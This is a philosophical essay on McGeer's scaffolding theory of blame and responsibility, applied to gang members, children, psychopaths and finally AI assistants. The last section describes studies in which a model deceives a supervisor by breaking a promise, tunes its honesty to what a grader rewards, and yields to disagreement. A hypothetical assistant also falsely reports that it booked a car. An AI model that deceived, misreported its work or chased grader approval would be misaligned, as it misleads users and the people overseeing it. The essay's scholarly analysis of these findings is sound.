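To say that the gang makes its members worse, we need some standard for judging it. Most people's disapproval of gangs isn't enough, because a majority can be wrong. Whole societies have accepted slavery, and as Jefferson and Sifferd observe, oppressed people may have every reason to blame their oppressors but no power to make anyone listen.

Holroyd suggested counting critics we can imagine but are unlikely to meet. Jefferson and Sifferd reply that if you can work out how an ideal audience would react, you can already work out what is right, so you no more need the audience than you need to imagine a perfectly good god. This isn't quite fair to Holroyd, because an imagined critic needn't be ideal. Bert, the philosopher who wrote "he" for everyone, might notice something new if he pictured a sharp feminist reading his essay. But a gang member can as easily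 imagine an even more ruthless gang, and Holroyd's suggestion gives no reason why he should listen to one imagined audience and ignore the other.

Consistency looks more promising, because it lets us criticise a group using principles the group already accepts. Gang members condemn violence and theft among themselves but don't apply the same rules to outsiders, and Jefferson and colleagues consider this a flaw in the members' reasoning. But a gang could consistently accept that its rivals are equally entitled to attack it. Most people also favour their friends and families. To explain why the gang's favouritism is worse, we need to know which kinds of favouritism are morally acceptable, and we can't work that out from consistency alone.

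Jefferson and colleagues also mention that gang members tend to die young, so membership is bad for them in the long run. But they accept that what is bad for a person isn't the same as what is morally bad, and a successful tax evader may never suffer for the evasion.

Jefferson and Sifferd's more practical advice is to listen to the people your actions affect and ask whether you could justify those actions to them. Gangs and incel forums both do badly on this test, since gangs have no reason to invite their victims' complaints and incels dismiss what women say about them. But the test assumes that the interests of the people affected matter, which these groups deny. Jefferson and Sifferd add that even listening may not be enough when the oppressed have accepted an oppressive norm.

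So defenders of the scaffolding view can't call an audience bad without a moral standard that is independent of audiences. Jefferson and colleagues openly rely on one, saying that identifying wrongdoing requires a commitment to objective moral reasons, which apply to people whatever their community accepts. They admit that the people judging the gang may have mistaken values too, but think that nobody can hold others responsible without relying on some values. This isn't a special weakness of the scaffolding view, because identifying the right standard is normally a task for ethics, not for a theory of responsibility.

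It is more awkward for McGeer, though, because she compares moral norms to the norms of a language. A construction is grammatical if nearly all speakers of the language accept it, but the gang's approval of an attack doesn't make the attack right. McGeer can reply that people need one another to work out what they owe each other but can still all get it wrong. That reply fits her view that good practices of blame develop moral understanding, but it also supports Gogoshin's distinction. If the old man's fear is a reason to lift him gently whatever the staff think, then responding to the staff's approval isn't the same as responding to that reason, even in a nursing home where both lead to gentle care.

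An independent standard also won't help a gang member who has no way of discovering it. Jefferson and Sifferd advise people to choose their moral audiences carefully, but the gang has helped to shape the judgement he would use to choose. His best hope may be his relationships outside the gang. He may still respond normally to his parents or his sister, and many members eventually leave as marriage and children become more important to them. Jefferson and colleagues think he is unlikely to change unless his surroundings support the change, so people outside the gang would have to do much of the work.

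## Whom is it appropriate to blame on this view?

On McGeer's view, a gang member who sees nothing wrong with beating up a rival may still be fit to be held responsible. McGeer requires only that other people's anger could make him more sensitive to the reasons he ignores, and that he can take their anger as a moral demand. This condition is modest enough to include people with bad values, which seems right, since they are often the ones we most want to blame. But a four-year-old or a man with severe brain damage may also meet the condition, and most people would hesitate to blame either.

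### A boy on a train

In *Inadequate Agency and Appropriate Anger*, Daphne Brandenburg (2019) imagines a four-year-old boy travelling by train with his father. The boy is so excited that he shouts about everything he sees and keeps pushing his father's shoulder. His father gets angry and tells him that he is bothering people who are trying to work or read. The boy steals a few glances around and whispers for the next fifteen minutes. As the train approaches a big station, he gets louder and louder again.

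Brandenburg thinks the boy doesn't deserve blame, because he can't yet work out for himself what he owes other passengers, or control himself when he is this excited. But his father really is angry, and the anger does some good. She cites research suggesting that mothers who respond reproachfully to antisocial behaviour help their children develop morally, and that the emotion in a parent's response shows a child how much a standard matters.

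She calls the father's response reproach. Reproach, in her sense, is an emotional response that challenges someone who has breached a norm and calls for some kind of answer. A raised eyebrow can be enough. Contempt is not reproach, because someone who feels contempt judges a person without asking anything of him. Blame is reproach that also communicates to the person that he showed ill will or disregard when he was already able to do better. Someone is "reproach-responsive" if reproach can make a reason he missed more salient to him, now or later, and may move him to act on it.

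Her other main example comes from a documentary by Louis Theroux about people with severe brain damage. A man named Earl bursts into the room and abuses his mother, who starts to cry. Theroux asks Earl if he has just lost a video game, and tells him he should apologise. Earl asks why, saying that she doesn't care. Theroux looks pointedly at the crying woman. Earl looks too, then apologises and gives her a big hug. Brandenburg doubts that this will help Earl notice his mother's distress the next time, but Theroux's reproach made him responsive to it there and then. She admits that Earl may only have wanted Theroux to like him.

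### Is reproach just blame?

Brandenburg argues that several leading theories don't clearly account for Earl and the boy. Michael McKenna, who compares blame to a move in a conversation, says exempt people can't be addressed through reactive attitudes. Earl and the boy can be, so they don't seem exempt. But they don't seem blameworthy either, since McKenna says a blameworthy person knows his act is wrong and does it freely. Vargas says we generally pretend to hold small children responsible. Brandenburg suspects he means that we don't really think they are blameworthy, but this overlooks the father's sincere anger.

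McGeer can easily explain why it is appropriate to reproach the boy. She has more trouble distinguishing him from a businessman who shouts into his phone in the same carriage. Other people's annoyance could make either more considerate, so neither seems exempt.

McGeer could reply that reproach and blame are the same thing, and Brandenburg thinks some of her remarks suggest this, but gives three reasons for keeping them apart. First, they convey different things to people about themselves. The businessman's fellow passengers assume that he can already keep his voice down, while the boy's father assumes only that his son can learn to. Second, sceptics such as Pereboom object to resentment and indignation, not to all mild reproach. If mild reproach develops people's moral agency just as well, McGeer hasn't shown that we need the harsher attitudes. Third, the distinction lets us criticise people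 for blaming too readily without telling them to stay silent. For example, some people keep giving electric shocks to a stranger because a man in a white coat tells them to. If most of us would have been unable to resist him, it may be right to reproach them but wrong to be indignant.

The first reason is the strongest, but it would be hard for McGeer to accept. Brandenburg says that someone is already able to respond to a reason if he responds to it in a range of relevantly similar circumstances. That is very close to the dispositional analysis, which McGeer rejects because it makes the failures of capable people look like glitches. If she reserved blame for people above Brandenburg's threshold, she would again have to explain why the businessman deserves blame for failing to lower his voice.

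McGeer could instead treat the difference as one of degree, so that the less of the skill someone has, the milder the anger toward them should be. This fits Strawson's remark that parents' treatment of a child is a compromise that keeps shifting in one direction. It doesn't fully answer Brandenburg's point, since it is still untrue that a child could have done better if he couldn't, even when he is told so mildly.

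Gary Watson's *La responsabilité et les limites du mal* (2012), the French translation of a 1987 essay, gives a different explanation of why we don't fully blame children. A young child has little idea of how he can hurt other people's feelings or of what counts as reasonable regard for them. Resentment expresses a demand for such regard, so it has no point as a demand when its target can't understand it. Watson adds that we exempt children even though showing them resentment often has good effects. If he is right, the boy isn't a proper target of blame merely because it would improve him. McGeer partly agrees, because she requires the boy to experience the anger as a moral demand. How many children meet her condition therefore depends on how much of the demand they have to understand.

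Adults can also hold a child responsible without getting angry. Larisa Svirsky, in *Holding Responsible Reconsidered*, describes a parent who holds a five-year-old responsible for not teasing his sister, and a therapist who holds a patient responsible for not injuring herself. Both enforce an expectation, and Svirsky thinks they typically should do so without resentment or similar attitudes. This is a problem for McGeer only if she claims that moral agency can't be built without reactive attitudes, which she needn't do.

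### Which disorders exempt someone?

In a note to *Scaffolding Agency*, McGeer says that people who resist blame are still proper targets of it if they have the psychological equipment to respond. Before concluding that someone lacks this equipment, she asks for good evidence of a psychological disorder, and ultimately of a neurological one.

Earl's brain damage is severe, yet he responded to reproach within a minute, so having a disorder isn't enough to exempt someone from blame. McGeer should therefore ask for evidence that the disorder has removed the person's susceptibility to reactive attitudes, which a diagnosis alone rarely provides. Some autistic people miss an annoyed look but respond readily to a plain complaint, and a woman who can't take in a complaint during a psychotic episode may be able to discuss it a month later. Requiring this evidence would also help McGeer respond to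 philosophers of disability, neurodiversity and madness who object to Strawson's exclusion of everyone he labels "insane" or "mentally disordered". *Strawsonian Responsibility and the Capacities Criterion* discusses their work.

Psychopaths are a harder case. A psychopath who has stolen from his sister may know that people call this wrong, and may accurately predict how angry she will be. He may even stop stealing from her because her anger is a nuisance. On McGeer's view, he is still exempt if he could never hear her anger as a claim about what he owes her, however well he manages her moods. If he could hear it that way but doesn't care to, he is like Tom, the carer who was gentle only when it won him approval, and we can blame him.

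Philosophers disagree about what psychopaths can do and about whether it matters. Wallace, Darwall and Watson think psychopaths are not morally responsible. Scanlon and Matthew Talbert think they can be, and neither makes blame depend on a capacity to comply with moral demands. McGeer's condition puts her closer to the first group in principle, but she sets a high bar for exempting people, so on her view we should keep blaming a psychopath until we have good evidence that he can't respond. Someone who thinks it is worse to blame the wrong person than to let a guilty one off would reverse the burden of proof. McGeer's best reason for her choice is that mistakenly exempting someone also harms him, because other people stop treating him as someone who could do better.

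Clinicians often have to avoid both mistakes with the same patient. In an earlier paper, *The nurturing stance* (2018), Brandenburg discusses how clinicians hold patients responsible while thinking that blame would be inappropriate. Hanna Pickard explains this by denying that a responsible person has to be a proper target of blame. Brandenburg thinks that this doesn't explain what clinicians do, and that they take a separate stance towards people whose abilities are undeveloped or impaired. McGeer largely agrees with Pickard about how to treat difficult people, but rejects her view that angry blame is essentially retributive. *Answerability Without Blame?* distinguishes a kind of blame that passes judgement on the wrongdoer himself and treats him as deserving hostility. It objects to this kind because it tends to end the conversation, which is especially destructive in therapy. The distinction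 would suit McGeer, whose defence of blame depends on the conversation continuing.

### Robert Harris

In July 1978 Robert Harris and his younger brother took a car from two sixteen-year-old boys in California to use in a bank robbery. Harris promised not to hurt the boys, then shot them both as they walked away. About fifteen minutes later he was eating what was left of the boys' lunch and laughing at his brother for feeling sick. On death row, other prisoners disliked him so much that they planned a party for the day of his execution.

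Watson uses the case to test the idea that blame is a kind of moral conversation. The philosopher Lawrence Stern had suggested that when we disapprove of someone, we normally believe he could come to share our principles. Harris seemed to have no interest in anyone's principles. If blame made sense only when there was a prospect of dialogue, the worst people would be exempt because they were so bad, which Watson thinks can't be right. The boy on the train doesn't understand what people expect of him, whereas Harris understood it and turned against it. Watson concludes that at this extreme, blame may be a denunciation made without hope of an adequate reply.

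McGeer is more hopeful. In a note to her 2014 paper, she calls Harris "exactly the sort of agent we should hold morally responsible", since blame might develop a capacity that may be only nascent in him. She agrees with Watson that refusing to meet moral demands isn't obviously the same as being unable to meet them. Harris also told one of his sisters that he had had his chance and taken the road to hell. This suggests that he could still see his life as having gone wrong through his own choices, though it isn't remorse.

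McGeer says that susceptibility is "not a success condition", meaning that someone can have it even if blame never works on him. That is reasonable after one quarrel, or ten, but the danger is that no amount of failure could ever count against her hope. If a student had excellent teachers for twenty years and never learned a word of Russian, we would begin to doubt that he could, even if his brain scans looked normal. McGeer needs to say whether a long record of failure can ever be evidence of incapacity by itself.

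Harris's childhood raises a different worry. He was born prematurely, hours after his father had kicked his mother in the stomach. His father often beat the children, and his mother came to hate Harris. According to his sister Barbara, he used to rub his little hands on his mother's leg to get affection, and she would push him away or hit him. He was the most sensitive of the nine children and cried at *Bambi*. At fourteen he went to a federal youth prison, where other inmates raped him several times. By adulthood, he was torturing animals for fun.

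Harris's history is especially troubling for the scaffolding view. Many theories can treat a bad childhood as background, but McGeer thinks that people develop moral sensitivity with other people's help, and that they deserve this help. Harris got almost none. It seems unfair to blame him for lacking moral sensitivity if, as the view holds, he couldn't have developed it alone and other people owed him their help.

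McGeer can answer that if people failed to give Harris what he needed as a child, it would be worse to go on withholding it. Treating him only as a dangerous animal would repeat what his parents did. This is a good reason to keep making moral demands of him, but less clearly a reason for the full indignation most people feel when they read about the hamburgers. If his capacity was only nascent, he resembles the boy on the train in that respect, and Brandenburg would presumably recommend reproach. But unlike the boy, he understood what a murder is. McGeer allows for this mixture to some extent when she says that we may have to retreat partly to the objective stance with someone like Harris, though she doesn't say how much of our anger should remain.

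McGeer's requirement of a disorder may also be arbitrary. She mentions that Harris might have had acquired sociopathy, a loss of moral feeling that can follow brain damage, and that this would complicate the case. The Los Angeles Times (1992), in a piece that mentions Harris, said that many aggressive children had endured abuse severe enough to have damaged their central nervous systems. If a scan had shown that the beatings injured Harris's brain, McGeer might exempt him. But if they had left him just as unreachable without any visible injury, she would still blame him. The scan would be better evidence that he couldn't respond, but it is hard to see why it should make him less blameworthy.

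Watson doesn't think Harris's childhood exempts him. Most of Harris's brothers and sisters managed to lead fairly normal lives, so nothing shows that he was bound to kill. But his childhood makes us see him as a victim, which is hard to reconcile with our anger at what he did to his own victims. It also makes us wonder whether we would have turned out any better in his place. Craig Agule, who writes about wrongdoers with terrible histories, likewise thinks blame and sympathy are both fitting and interfere with each other. He thinks such cases raise questions about whether and how we should blame someone, and show less about whether the person is responsible than philosophers have assumed. McGeer could accept this and still call Harris a responsible agent. But the worry about fairness would remain, because it is partly about what he could have done in 1978, which no later effort to reach him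 could change.

### People who can't answer

California executed Harris in 1992, so nobody can develop his capacities now. People still blame him, and they blame other people who will never hear about it, including tyrants who died centuries ago. McGeer discusses such cases in the same note, where she sketches an evolutionary theory of blame. She suggests that natural selection shaped attitudes like resentment because they get other people to follow norms better. This is their primary function, and blame is appropriate only so far as it is apt to serve it. She infers two conditions:

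1. The person blamed must be capable of responding suitably to the demand.
2. The person blaming must be suitably connected to him, so that he is in a position to respond.

These conditions help explain why it is appropriate to blame the man on his deathbed who knows exactly what he did. He will never act again, but he can still hear you and say that he is sorry.

Blaming the dead is different. Suppose you find letters in which your grandfather, who died before you were born, boasts of cheating a widow out of her house. He presumably met the first condition while he was alive, but you can't meet the second. McGeer says your anger may still be appropriate in an extended sense, because blame can acquire secondary functions connected with its primary one. When you condemn your grandfather in front of your children, you tell them that he was capable of behaving better, that someone should have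 held him to account, and that you accept the norm he broke and would defend it. They also learn what behaviour would bring the same anger on them, so your blame may scaffold their capacities instead of his.

This is plausible as far as it goes. People write letters to dead relatives, and nobody takes this as evidence that letters aren't for communicating with their addressees. They can write to the dead only because they already write to the living. Similarly, telling your children that you would have confronted your grandfather makes sense only if we do confront people.

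But you might read the letters alone in the attic and never mention them to anyone. Your anger then doesn't signal or teach anything to other people, yet it seems just as appropriate as it would be at the dinner table. McGeer could reply that this kind of anger is generally useful, even if it does nothing here. But if general usefulness is enough, it isn't clear why she needs the second condition. She might do better to treat that condition as a rule about confronting people. You can't sensibly demand an answer from your grandfather, but you can still be angry with him because of what he did and what he was able to understand.

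### Is blame really a signal?

If signalling can explain blame that never reaches its target, perhaps it can explain other blame too. In *Moral torch fishing*, David Shoemaker and Manuel Vargas (2019) argue that the leading theories of blame all need awkward repairs to deal with apparent counterexamples. They propose that blame is unified by its function of signalling the blamer's commitment to certain norms. On their view, the function McGeer treats as secondary is the main one, and her extended sense of "appropriate" looks like one of these repairs.

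Their theory easily covers many cases. You signal your commitment to keeping promises both when you shout at the friend who left you at the hospital and when you complain about her to somebody else. The theory may also explain what is wrong with hypocrisy. Suppose a manager who falsifies her own expenses tells off a trainee for doing the same. The trainee might well learn something, so the scaffolding could work. Adam Piovarchy, in *Hypocritical Blame as Dishonest Signalling*, thinks hypocritical blame is objectionable because the blamer isn't sufficiently committed to the norm she is enforcing, and because tolerating it threatens a system of signals that helps people follow valuable norms. McGeer can give part of the same explanation, because a trainee who knows about the manager's expenses is more likely to protest than to listen.

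A function that blame serves in every case may still not explain its other functions. In *What's the Point of Blame*, the 2016 paper that Bagley criticises, Miranda Fricker starts with blame that one person communicates to another. She takes its point to be bringing their moral understanding closer together, then tests whether she can explain other kinds of blame as derived from it. McGeer could use the same method. McGeer has a good explanation of why you want an answer from your friend and calm down when you get one. If you were angry only to show your commitment to promises, you could stop as soon as everyone had heard you. Shoemaker and Vargas could say that you are waiting for your friend to signal her own commitment, which would explain the same facts. The evolutionary story doesn't decide between them either, since people in small groups would have needed to know both who would defend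 the norms and how to improve one another.

Signalling also has a weakness as a defence of blame, because people can show commitment to a norm in other ways. In *How Not to Defend Moral Blame*, Andreas Menges discusses Wallace's defence of open blame, on which people form a moral community partly by showing one another, through blame, which obligations they are committed to. Menges also notes that Watson describes Gandhi and Martin Luther King as confronting their oppressors without blaming them in an objectionable way, and nobody doubted what they stood for. McGeer faces a similar challenge from mild reproach, but she can at least say that anger draws the offender into an exchange, which a public statement of principle might not do.

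McGeer also has to explain why blame's secondary functions don't make everyone an appropriate target. The court at Autun could show its opposition to theft by trying rats, and a family could show its opposition to violence by blaming a relative who can't understand what he did. She can rule out these cases by applying her first condition even where scaffolding is impossible, so that only someone who has, or once had, the capacity to respond is a proper target. Blaming the rats would then convey something false about them, however sincerely the court opposed theft. Scaffolding explains why that capacity matters, though Wallace could reach the same result by appealing to fairness. But when people blame the dead, or politicians they will never meet, the value of the blame has to come mostly from its effect on other people.

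## Which of the conditions could an artificial agent meet?

McGeer and Pettit designed their conditions for human beings, and either of them might object to applying them to an artificial agent. But the scaffolding view doesn't require an agent to be human. It requires a susceptibility to reactive attitudes, experienced as moral address, and doesn't specify the psychology behind that susceptibility. McGeer adds only that the agent's objective features must explain a "characteristic developmental sensitivity" to feedback. People have this sensitivity because of their brains, their childhoods and their strong feelings about what others think of them. McGeer expects the feelings to matter a good deal. If susceptibility in her sense turned out to require feelings, most machines would fail the condition, but that would be a discovery about how susceptibility works, not part of its definition.

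Suppose you are leaving hospital again, and this time you ask an AI assistant to book you a car for four o'clock. The assistant is a program built on a language model, and it can send messages and make bookings. It promises to book the car, doesn't do it, and tells you it has. You stand outside with your bag and type it an angry message.

Whether the assistant is a fit target for this message depends partly on whether it can recognise the message as a moral demand, be moved by it, and become lastingly more sensitive to reasons. These three conditions spell out McGeer's requirement of susceptibility. Her work with Pettit adds a concern for an audience that works through reasons. Her account of blame as an exchange adds the ability to answer, including by protesting when you are wrong, and her evolutionary account adds that you and the assistant must be suitably connected. McGeer says a responsible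 agent needs only susceptibility, so the last three conditions describe how susceptibility normally works and when blame is appropriate. A machine that failed one of those three would be unusual but not automatically exempt.

### Recognising a demand

To recognise a demand, an artificial assistant would have to register that you are judging what it did by some standard, that the standard applies to it, and that it owes you a reply. Sorting angry messages from friendly ones, which a simple program can do, is not enough. If the assistant had booked you a taxi, you could test whether it can tell a complaint about a broken promise from a complaint about the colour of the car, or whether it notices when you are blaming it for something the taxi firm did.

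Language models can already do much of this in text. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) includes a model's written reasoning from just before it broke a promise to a supervisor. The model wrote, "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor." The researchers selected this example, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what produces its behaviour. But the description is accurate, and it would be strained to say the model had no grasp of what a broken promise is.

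The harder question is what "experienced as" means. If it refers to conscious experience, a machine without consciousness cannot meet the condition, however well it understands the person blaming it. Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, think that present and near-future systems plausibly lack phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is nothing it is like to be one. But experiencing something as a reprimand can also just mean taking it as one. McGeer needs the phrase to exclude creatures like the dog that stops chewing shoes out of fear. The dog presumably feels something but doesn't understand what it is being blamed for, so the phrase seems to require understanding, not feeling, in addition to susceptibility.

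Understanding a demand in the right way may still involve feeling. Coleen Macnamara holds that giving uptake to a reactive attitude, or taking it in as it was meant, means feeling guilt and expressing it by making amends. On that view, an assistant that apologizes and books another car hasn't taken in your anger unless it feels guilty. McGeer can't require guilt every time, because she also accepts indignant protest as a fitting reply, but indignation is a feeling too. Her theory values guilt largely because it keeps a wrongdoer's attention on what went wrong, gives priority to putting it right and makes a repeat less likely, so she could accept a different state that had these effects in the assistant. Someone who thinks guilt matters because it hurts will not accept that substitute.

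Consciousness may matter more to what a machine deserves. McGeer argues that people deserve blame because it supports a capacity that is part of what makes them persons. But it is hard to see what we could owe to something for which nothing can go well or badly. So a machine that isn't conscious might meet her condition for being a responsible agent, yet fall outside her argument that responsible agents deserve to be treated as such. That would be a problem for McGeer, because she recommends her view on the ground that it links being a responsible agent to deserving to be treated as one.

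### Being moved, and staying moved

The model that described its own deception went on to deceive. Like a psychopath who knows what people call wrong, it could apply the category without being deterred. To meet the next condition, the assistant must be able to treat your wait outside the hospital as a reason not to repeat what it did.

Altehenger, Menges and Schulte draw on Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's theory of desire to argue that the behaviour of AI systems can manifest their quality of will. They conclude that such systems can be blameworthy in the "attributability" sense, in which an act counts against an agent because it reflects something about that agent. If they are right, a machine can have goals that amount to caring, or failing to care, about you. A critic will say that a state can steer behaviour as a desire does without being a desire.

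Even if the critic is wrong, McGeer's account requires more than a bad will. In their paper on the point of blame, Altehenger and Menges borrow the philosopher Christian List's minimal definition of an agent as something with states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and the ability to act on both. They observe that toddlers, psychopaths and many animals also fit this definition. McGeer would ask whether your complaint can change what the assistant gives weight to. If, after hearing how long you waited, it checked without instructions whether anyone else was waiting for a car it had promised, that would be some evidence that your complaint can.

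The change also has to last. Within one conversation, the assistant can use your complaint to put things right. But a conversation doesn't normally alter a language model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds, so the complaint has no effect on the next conversation unless the system has stored a note. Relying on a note doesn't disqualify the assistant. A forgetful man who writes "check the booking" in his diary has found a way to be more reliable, and on McGeer's view a capacity need not sit entirely inside the agent. But the note has to make the assistant more sensitive to a reason, rather than only add a rule about cars.

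Altehenger and Menges describe two ways blame could produce longer-lasting changes, and they see no obstacle in principle to either. The system might pass complaints to a human supervisor, who reprograms it if the complaints seem fair. Or it might learn for itself, starting from a large "blame database" and adding new instances as people blame it.

By McGeer's standard, reprogramming wouldn't make the machine a responsible agent, because the supervisor, not the machine, hears and judges the complaint. A machine that learns from the complaints comes closer, but what it learns may be too narrow. After a thousand angry messages, the assistant might check every car booking and still report undelivered medicine as delivered. Good evidence of a lasting gain would be that the assistant behaves better months later, when nobody is complaining, in cases that look quite different but involve the same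 reason.

Altehenger and Menges also think machines might respond to blame more easily than people do, because a machine that has learned its lesson can't then fail through weakness of will. This is too optimistic about language models. They usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model in the same situation may keep a promise nine times and break it the tenth. McGeer's hard problem was that a capable person's failure looks like a glitch, and a language model's failure may really be the result of a random draw. McGeer could still say that the assistant is a proper target if your anger can make it more reliable. But "you could have booked the car" would then be true in much the same way as "the horse could have run faster", unless saying it to the assistant has an effect that saying it to the horse can't have.

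### Does the audience strengthen the reason or replace it?

In McGeer and Pettit's account, caring what an audience thinks should make an agent more sensitive to the reasons the audience judges by. Nothing about this is unique to humans. A model that works out how a critic would object to its answer, and so notices a real flaw, does roughly what the reviewer does when she imagines the author reading her lazy review. It is less clear whether models respond to audiences in this way or just give in to them or try to please them.

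*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tests how language models respond to disagreement. The researchers asked each model which of two latitudes belonged to a certain city, gave it advice from an invented second model, and let it answer again. They controlled whether the second model agreed, disagreed or offered nothing, and set its stated accuracy anywhere from 50 to 100 per cent. They also varied whether the first model could see its original answer. Their main subject, Google's Gemma 3 12B, answered 2,000 questions under each of 36 conditions.

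Gemma changed its answer 13.1 per cent of the time when it could see its earlier answer and 32.5 per cent of the time when it couldn't. When the advice contradicted its answer, those rates rose to 39.2 per cent and 85 per cent. The difference between seeing and not seeing the answer disappeared when the researchers attributed the visible answer to another model, so Gemma seemed to stick to an answer because it was its own. But with its answer hidden, Gemma overreacted to opposing advice, shifting its confidence 2.58 times as much as an ideal reasoner would have. Agreeing advice shifted its confidence by about the right amount.

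Gemma switched its answer more often when the adviser was more accurate and less often when it was more confident itself, which is a sensible way to treat a critic whose opinion is evidence. But when an adviser who was right only half the time on a two-way question, and so no better than chance, disagreed, Gemma still switched more often than not unless its confidence was above about 77 per cent. Part of that is noise, because Gemma sometimes changed its answer without any advice, but disagreement by itself seems to have had some influence.

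The study provides little direct evidence about blame, since nobody was angry with Gemma and the subject was geography. The models are also well behind those now in use. People cling to their own choices too, and this doesn't exempt them from responsibility. The method is more useful, because it separates the quality of a critic's evidence from the fact that the critic disagrees. A moral version of the study would separately vary how sound an objection is and how displeased the objector sounds. An agent that meets McGeer and Pettit's condition should respond mostly to the soundness of the objection.

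Højmark and colleagues came closer to a moral test. They studied snapshots of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points during reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's outputs and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI had given these snapshots no safety training. If the grader rewards honest work, a model that aims to do honest work will behave the same as one that aims only to please the grader. To tell them apart, the researchers changed what the model thought the grader would reward.

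The researchers trained two copies of the same snapshot on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. The other learned the reverse. The researchers used documents rather than stating these preferences in the instructions because a capable model may detect a test and give whatever answer it predicts the testers want. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain editing tool, during a task it could finish only by using that tool.

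An early snapshot broke its promise 40 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 24 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late snapshot the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. A second test, in which the model had an incentive to falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar pattern. Even on trivial choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code, the grader's influence generally grew during training, while the relative influence of users, leaders and EU law changed comparatively little.

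This closely resembles the test the new manager set for the two carers in the nursing home, where Tom changed to suit the manager and Irene didn't. A grader's preference for finished tasks is no evidence that a promise has stopped binding, so a model that responded to the promise itself should have shown almost no gap. The late snapshot wasn't following its developers' wishes either, because in the 9 per cent condition it mostly kept its promise even after learning that OpenAI's leaders wanted the task finished. It apparently responded to the grader much as the violinist who would have played out of tune for applause responded to the crowd.

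The early snapshot was unlike Irene, though. The grader influenced it less, but it still broke its promise about a quarter of the time, even when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. An agent can be unresponsive to both an audience and the reason to keep a promise.

These results come from one training run of one family of models on short tasks, and they don't show how the finished product would behave. The invented documents may also have altered the snapshots in ways the researchers didn't intend. Højmark and colleagues do cite signs of the same tendency in newer models, including Anthropic's report that unspoken reasoning about graders increased while it trained Claude Fable 5.

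The comparison between snapshots bears most on whether an artificial agent could meet the audience condition in principle. If training can make a model's honesty depend more on a grader, this dependence isn't a fixed feature of machines, and other training might reduce it. Højmark and colleagues warn that this may be difficult, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader rewards earns the same scores as an honest one. To show that it met the audience condition, a model would have to change its position when the audience gave it a good reason, but not merely because the audience's preferences had changed.

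### Answering, and answering back

Suppose the assistant replies that you had told it that morning to spend nothing without your confirmation, and that it asked you to confirm the car but got no answer. That would be a fair protest against blame for the missing car, though not for the false report, and you would owe the assistant a correction.

Altehenger and Menges doubt that current systems can take part in such an exchange. They say that language models such as ChatGPT can't explain or justify how they reach decisions, and often even a system's designers don't know why it reached one. Engineers are trying to build systems that people can understand, for instance by adding something like a flight recorder, but Altehenger and Menges point out that these systems may still not understand us.

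Their standard seems too strict for justification. To justify what you did, you need a good reason, which you can have without an accurate history of how you decided. People often invent their reasons afterwards, as Gogoshin observes in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, and we still argue with them. An accurate history matters more when the assistant is explaining itself or apologising. If it says it forgot, you want to know that it didn't just skip the job.

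Altehenger and Menges count it as an advantage that a well-programmed machine needn't respond to blame with counter-blame. McGeer would think a machine that never did so lacks something. She thinks the blamer may be the one who needs correcting, and an assistant that accepts every complaint can't correct a mistaken blamer. Sticking to an answer because it is one's own and dropping it because somebody disagrees are both poor substitutes for protest, and Gemma's behaviour in the latitude experiment illustrates both. Protest is justified when the complaint is unsound, so a machine would show the ability to protest by resisting unsound complaints and accepting sound ones, however angrily people made them.

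One objection is that no machine can really answer blame, because it can't feel guilty and so can't be forgiven. Gogoshin finds this objection in Dina Babushkina's work and calls the result a "blame vacuum". She agrees that a mere performance of sorrow would probably leave the blamer unsatisfied, but adds that many human wrongdoers, such as people struggling with addiction or mental disorder, can't give us that satisfaction either.

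An apology can also satisfy people too easily. In the anagram experiment McGeer helped run, the repentant partner who satisfied the students was a scripted program. A convincing apology is therefore easy to produce, and the comfort it gives is poor evidence that the assistant will do better.

### Whom would you be talking to?

McGeer says that the person who blames must be connected to the person blamed in a way that lets the person blamed respond. When you phone your friend, you are talking to the same woman who stayed on her sofa and who may drive you next time. Your message to the assistant goes into a single conversation, while the same model conducts thousands of others. If you are addressing whatever exists in that conversation, it will never deal with you again after you close the window. If you are addressing the model, your message won't reach it unless the company later uses the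 message for training, and by then the company may have replaced the model.

Companies don't usually build and sell assistants that remember their dealings with you for years and change through them, but an assistant that did could stand in roughly the relation McGeer describes. Before calling it a suitable target of blame, you would want to know that a complaint made on Monday reaches whatever system acts on Tuesday.

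Altehenger and Menges think less is required. Following T. M. Scanlon, they treat blame partly as a way of adjusting relationships, and they argue that we can have one-sided relationships with machines. Their example is based on Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*, whose duties include drawing up the staff plan. In their version, an AI system has the job. It works well for a long time, then starts neglecting the plan to search the internet for deals, and the household suffers quarrels and needless dismissals. The users stop relying on the system and order a new one. Altehenger and Menges compare them to donors who give less to a charity after it misuses their money, and to owners who lose the desire to play with a pet that has hurt them.

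These are real relationships, and it makes sense to revise them. But users who order a replacement are treating the system as they would a faulty boiler. In Strawson's terms, they are managing it and no longer making demands of it. In the relationship that matters to McGeer, each party makes demands of the other. Gogoshin wouldn't want anyone to build a machine that could take part in such a relationship as an equal. She thinks robots are desirable only if they remain subject to human moral demands, because an autonomous kind of robot might pursue its own flourishing at the expense of ours. This objection presupposes that someone might be able to build such a machine.

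### Blaming machines that fail the conditions

Altehenger and Menges think their case for blaming machines holds even if machines meet none of these conditions. They ask whether blame would still serve enough of its useful purposes when directed at a machine. They give up retribution, which they don't value anyway, because they doubt that blame can harm a system that probably has no painful experiences. But we can still use blame to protest, to start a conversation about what happened, and to signal our values to other people, even if the machine understands none of it. If a self-driving car prioritises getting its passengers home quickly over pedestrians' safety, the pedestrians can object to stand up for themselves. Altehenger and Menges conclude that we have a "pro tanto" reason to blame AI systems, meaning a reason that others may outweigh.

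They also answer the complaint that it is wrong to blame something that isn't blameworthy. Such blame is usually wrong, they say, because it harms its target and is therefore unfair or undeserved. If blame doesn't harm the machine, this objection doesn't apply.

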